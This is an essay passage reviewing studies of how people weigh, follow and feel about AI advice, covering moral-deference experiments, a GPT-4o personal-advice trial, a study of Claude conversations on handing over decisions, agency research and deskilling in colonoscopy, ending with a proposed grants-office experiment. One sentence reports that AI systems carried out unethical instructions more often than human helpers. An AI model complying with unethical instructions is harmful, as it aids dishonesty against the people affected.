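The grants officer signs every recommendation because the example requires it. Parts of the argument depend on whether real people treat AI advice as she does, which is an empirical question. The deskilling argument predicts that people who follow advice get worse at judging, and the defence of delegation assumes that they chose to rely on the system. Researchers have measured how far AI advice moves people's opinions, how often they act on it, and how much they feel that their actions are their own. Most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks, and few measured more than one of the three.

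### Whether people weigh the advice

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes and colleagues gave British adults everyday dilemmas with a selfish option and an altruistic one. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point slider between the two options.

In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than the AI, but advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

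The 490 people in the second study believed that they were helping to test a new system called AdviceAI. It gave one group useful answers to their questions and, on the researchers' instructions, gave the other group useless ones. For example, when someone in the second group asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first group rated its advice at 38 and the second at −33. Both groups then saw the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma they had already answered. Selfish advice moved each group about 18 points towards the selfish option, so the study found no sign that the earlier bad answers had made AdviceAI less persuasive.

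The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation. AdviceAI was useful to everyone beforehand and always recommended the selfish option. One group read the same arguments as before. A second group read a recommendation without arguments, lengthened with a neutral summary of the dilemma. A third group read absurd arguments, namely that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, that aliens look out for fair laptop sales, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

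The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Good arguments did not do significantly better than no arguments. Judging by the averages, they moved people roughly 10 points, so they may have added a small effect that the study couldn't separate from chance.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer case by case, checking whether a piece of advice seems good enough and, if nothing is obviously wrong with it, giving some weight to the mere fact that the AI recommended it. They also describe an independent experiment by Krügel and colleagues, which used a single dilemma about sacrificing one person for others. ChatGPT's advice in that experiment was as persuasive without a justification as with one.

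Some participants in the third study may not have been deferring in Howell's sense. Participants already knew the main reason for selling the laptop online, the extra $100, and the neutral summary reminded them of it. A recommendation might have prompted some of them to take that reason more seriously. To rule this out, researchers would need dilemmas whose decisive reason people are unlikely to think of unaided.

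The people in this study were also far from being executors. They gave the recommendation some weight but didn't let it decide the matter, as the grants officer does. The groups given good arguments or none averaged 25 points on the altruistic side of the scale before the advice and still averaged 17 afterwards.

They had also read what AdviceAI wrote, since otherwise the squirrels would have made no difference. An officer who looks only at the last line of each file would miss even errors this obvious. Rejecting the squirrels also takes much less judgement than noticing that a file leaves out the poor streets in a prosperous village. The third study therefore shows that people catch glaring errors in advice they read, but not how many plausible errors they would catch.

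Of the four things the officer might lose, these results bear most directly on understanding. They suggest that she may not recover it just because the system explains itself. People who read good arguments said they had rethought their answers more than people who read none, but both groups' answers moved about as far. If officers are similar, adding a better explanation to each file may make them feel more thoughtful without much changing what they sign.

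### Distrusting the adviser and moving anyway

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK judged human or artificial advisers who gave advice on moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. Overall, people were more averse to artificial advisers than to human ones, and especially averse to advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice. They expected AI systems to be utilitarian, and even those who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

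Landes and colleagues found that participants who distrusted such advisers were still persuaded by them. This is possible because the trust rating measured their opinion of the adviser, while the slider measured their opinion of a laptop. If a man who seems slightly drunk tells you that the station is to the left, you may think him a poor guide and still turn left, because left looks plausible and you have nothing better to go on.

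A University of Regensburg doctoral dissertation by Wolff (not the philosopher of that name) fits this explanation. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice to stick to a moral rule shifted people's choices, while utilitarian advice had hardly any effect. Advice from an AI had about as much influence as advice from a human. So people resisted some of the advice because of what it recommended, not because of who gave it.

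It can be reasonable to be influenced by an untrustworthy adviser. If a drunk man points to a sign for the station, you can read the sign yourself. The worry is that a recommendation may influence people without their noticing, and there is some evidence that this happens. In the third study, participants mostly reported that AdviceAI had not affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change them.

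This is a problem for the reply that delegating can be an exercise of autonomy, since that requires a decision to rely on the system. People who shift towards an AI's recommendation while believing that they have ignored it haven't made that decision. The foundation also couldn't find out whether its officers weigh the recommendations by asking them, because an officer might sincerely but wrongly say that she treats the system as one opinion among several.

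### Whether they act on it

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of people's decisions about their own lives, where following advice takes more commitment than moving a slider to answer a question about someone else's laptop. The researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents to different types of twenty-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group.

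The question evidently covers some advice that is very easy to follow, since most people in the control group answered yes about their hobbies. The answers are all self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers. The trial had no group that talked to a friend or a counsellor, so it can't show whether people follow AI advice more readily than human advice.

The 75.6% figure also doesn't estimate how many people are executors. A woman who took up GPT-4o's suggestion to ask her manager for Fridays off may have thought about it for a week first. The trial didn't record how people decided, but it measured how actively they took part in the conversation by counting their messages, questions and objections. Those who questioned GPT-4o more were about as likely to follow its advice as those who questioned it less. So active users followed the advice too, though someone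 can ask many questions and still leave the decision to the adviser.

People didn't become much more cautious when more was at stake. They were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems, but even with the most serious ones, 62% said that they had followed it. How often people followed advice also didn't clearly depend on how consequential, irreversible or time-consuming another AI model rated it. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that people misjudge the limits of what an AI can do. People may do so, but following good advice about a serious problem is sensible, and the trial didn't establish whether each person's advice was good for them. It established only that very little of the advice was dangerous. Without the researchers' filter for harmful messages, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one that might have been harmful.

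The trial also bears on when delegation might count as a person's own. The researchers told participants that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution, so everyone had at least some of the information a careful delegator needs. Most followed it anyway. When GPT-4o had details about a participant's life and circumstances, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think the details probably let it tailor its suggestions. That would help make the delegation true to the person's values, although knowing someone's age and questionnaire answers is not the same as knowing what she cares about.

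The results for well-being are a problem for consequentialists who defend following AI advice because it makes people better off. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, and at the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice they got improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so it may only mean that people who are ready to change something tend to feel better anyway.

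This is weak evidence against the consequentialist. Three weeks is a short time in a career or a marriage, the model dates from May 2024, and one conversation can't do much. The trial also measured benefits to the person who asked, while the strongest consequentialist reply concerns benefits to other people, such as the lunch club's members. But the trial doesn't support the claim that people are better off for following a chatbot's personal advice.

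### Handing over the words as well

*Who's in Charge?* examined what people do when no researcher has arranged the conversation, using 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. No researcher read the conversations. One AI model removed those that were plainly irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the rest and summarised the patterns it found. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so the two could still have disagreed often about whether a case was moderate or severe.

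One of the patterns is action distortion, which occurs when a person's actions don't fit her own values. Conversations seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured action distortion *potential*, meaning how far she handed value-laden decisions and actions over to Claude. The potential is severe if she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the four researchers, puts the severe rate at about 1 in 6,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 17,000 severe cases daily.

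The grants officer wouldn't be among them. She regularly hands over one important kind of decision, which is closer to the moderate level. Anthropic found that level in about 1 conversation in 113. All these rates are per conversation, not per person, and about 40% of the conversations concerned software. The share of people who ever hand over decisions in this way could be much larger if many do it occasionally, or smaller if a few do it every day.

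In severe cases, some users had Claude write their romantic messages over fifty or a hundred exchanges. It supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. They sent each message with little or no change, reported the reply and asked for the next one. Others asked for complete scripts for break-ups or job interviews, and a few said they couldn't think for themselves. According to Anthropic, these users asked for this help and Claude provided it without pushing them into it.

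Measuring the potential for harm doesn't show that harm occurred. *Who's in Charge?* compares this potential to a patient's relationship with her doctor, who controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her health. The doctor could easily lead her to act against her own values, but may never do so. Similarly, a shy man who sends a message Claude wrote, word for word, may have found a better way to say what he meant.

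About 0.018% of conversations, or 1 in 5,600, showed signs of actual distortion. Most involved people who had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives, and then regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their own intuition. The true figure is probably higher, because many people who regret a message will never tell the chatbot.

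"It wasn't me" is close to the robot objection's claim about authorship, and these people came to it without any philosophical argument. But they said it after the message had led to a quarrel or a rejection. Someone whose message led to a second date had no reason to come back and disown it. Users were also more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion, but less likely than average when there were signs that they had acted against their values. So it is hard to tell whether people regretted their messages because the words weren't theirs or because the messages failed.

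The study also measures a different problem from the one the robot objection raises. *Who's in Charge?* assesses whether a person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit her values. It doesn't treat deference as disempowering in itself, since children defer to parents and some adults choose to defer. An officer who signed everything would count as fully empowered if her system matched her values perfectly, but under the robot objection she would still be an executor. The 1 in 6,000 figure is therefore not a count of executors, or of people whom AI has harmed.

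The 75.6% in the British trial is the share of people who said they had followed some advice from a conversation arranged to provide it. The Claude study's much smaller number covers people who hand over decisions in many parts of their lives, and it comes from conversations about everything from software to divorce. It seems common to follow a chatbot's advice but rare to hand over decisions so broadly.

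### The feeling of having done it

Psychologists have studied how it feels to carry out somebody else's decision since at least the 1960s, when Stanley Milgram ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. He thought obedience made people feel less like the agents of their actions. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested this with real penalties in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*. Participants took turns in pairs. In one group, a participant could press a key to take money from her partner. In a second group, she could press it to give her partner a real shock. She earned money each time she did so. Sometimes she chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do.

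People may make excuses when asked how responsible they feel, so Caspar and colleagues also used an indirect measure. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and the participant estimated the delay. People tend to perceive an effect as coming sooner after an action when they acted voluntarily, which psychologists call intentional binding. Participants estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds on average when they had chosen freely and 437 when they were following orders, which was about the same as for passive movements. Orders to harm the other person and orders to leave them alone had the same effect, so guilt can't explain the difference.

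In a smaller second experiment, participants rated their responsibility at 87% when they had chosen freely and 35% when they had obeyed. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) used online meetings to replicate the finding about delays. Its participants gave out penalties but never received them.

People sometimes obey machines. *Robots in the moral loop* cites an experiment in which robots in positions of authority got about as much obedience as humans did. But an AI recommendation is not an order, and nobody is there to make the grants officer follow it. The study closest to the officer's situation is *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), in which military cadets playing drone operators decided whether to attack when enemies were present but bystanders might be hurt. They did this without AI, with an AI that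 favoured attacking, and with one that favoured holding back. The AI's leaning influenced their decisions in the hard cases. The cadets said they felt less responsible with either AI than without one, although an indirect measure indicated a stronger sense of agency in the hard cases than in the easy ones.

If officers are like these cadets, the loss of answerability is partly psychological. An officer who has the final say but feels less responsible for the decision will be less inclined to find out, before the food bank's manager calls, why it was refused.

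The indirect measure is disputed. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that people's estimates of delay were much the same whether they acted alone or with a partner, and whether the partner was a human or a computer. On this evidence, binding mainly reflects how predictable the effect is, and only partly how much control a person has. The cadets' mixed results may therefore come from a problem with the measure and be weak evidence about the cadets themselves.

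Even a perfect measure would capture only the feeling of authorship. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) mentions gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. They feel in control of something they don't control. Similarly, an officer who enjoys pressing the approve button may feel like the author of a decision she never considered.

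Didion and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which a person gives the instructions and a computer carries them out. In two experiments, participants felt agency over the computer's immediate response but had no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome. But when the researchers asked them to think about it, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it meant something to them and their instruction had been specific.

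This gives some support to the idea that delegated decisions can be a person's own. By this standard, an officer would probably say the grants were hers if she had told the system exactly how to weigh poverty against durability, but probably not if she had told it to pick good projects. But the outcomes in these experiments were events in a simple computer task. People might answer differently about a refusal that closed a lunch club, since they would have a motive to disown it.

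They may already use delegation for that purpose. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) describes 13 experiments with over 8,000 people, who behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to an AI than when they did the tasks themselves. The AI systems also carried out unethical instructions more often than human helpers did. Afterwards, many participants wanted to go back to doing the tasks themselves, which suggests they had not become comfortable with delegating.

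### Whether the skill survives

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect deskilling. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after the system was introduced than before.

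The comparison was observational, so something else may have changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. If the system did cause the decline, that is a serious warning, because these were experts and the change took only months. But spotting a growth on a screen takes attention and a trained eye. Weighing a theatre against a food bank also takes a view about what matters, which may fade more slowly or not at all. If that view does fade, it may be harder to recover, because a doctor can learn from a laboratory test whether the growth she removed was dangerous, while the officer seldom learns whether she was right.

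Some of the Claude conversations seem to show the end of the same process. Severe dependence appeared in about 1 in 2,500 of them. One group of users consulted Claude on almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. But each rating came from a single conversation, so it can't show what the user was like a year earlier. Some of these users may have turned to Claude because they were already in crisis, in which case it may have been helping them get through the day.

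According to *Who's in Charge?*, deskilling disempowers people only when they need the lost skill to see the world accurately, know what they value or act on their values. Virtue ethicists would say that moral judgement is such a skill.

The question of skill is more urgent for the idea that delegation must be revocable. The officer is free to go back to reading files tomorrow, but if her judgement has declined, she will do the job worse than she used to, and applicants will suffer from her mistakes while she relearns it.

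### An experiment in the grants office

A better study would follow people who make real decisions for long enough that their judgment could change. Several foundations could randomly assign their officers to one of four groups for a year. The first group would work without an AI system. The second would see the system's recommendation before deciding, as the grants officer does. The third would enter their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and the fourth would use an AI adviser that asks questions but never makes recommendations.

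Every month, the researchers would slip in a few old applications with plausible but wrong recommendations, without making any payments on them. This would show which officers check the recommendations and which accept them unchecked. At the end of the year, the researchers would switch off every system and have all the officers decide the same set of past applications, whose results the foundations already know. Each officer would also explain a refusal to somebody playing the applicant.

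To detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% with reasonable confidence, the study would need about 350 test decisions in each group, and in practice more, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. Thirty officers per group, each deciding twenty files, would probably be enough.

If officers who saw the recommendations first did much worse at the end of the study, the deskilling argument would have the evidence it lacks, and consequentialists would have a reason to make officers practise. If they did as well as the other officers, the argument that officers should decide some cases themselves in case the system fails would be much weaker. If officers who entered their own decisions first kept their skill with little harm to the applicants, foundations could adopt that arrangement without settling the philosophical dispute.

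Even if the experiment showed that a year of signing left officers content, just as skilled and just as able to explain a refusal, Kantians and consequentialists would still disagree about whether the officers had lost anything. Neither this experiment nor those above can show whether being an executor is bad in itself, because they measure what happens to people who follow advice, while step 4 of the objection is a claim about what those people's lives ought to contain.
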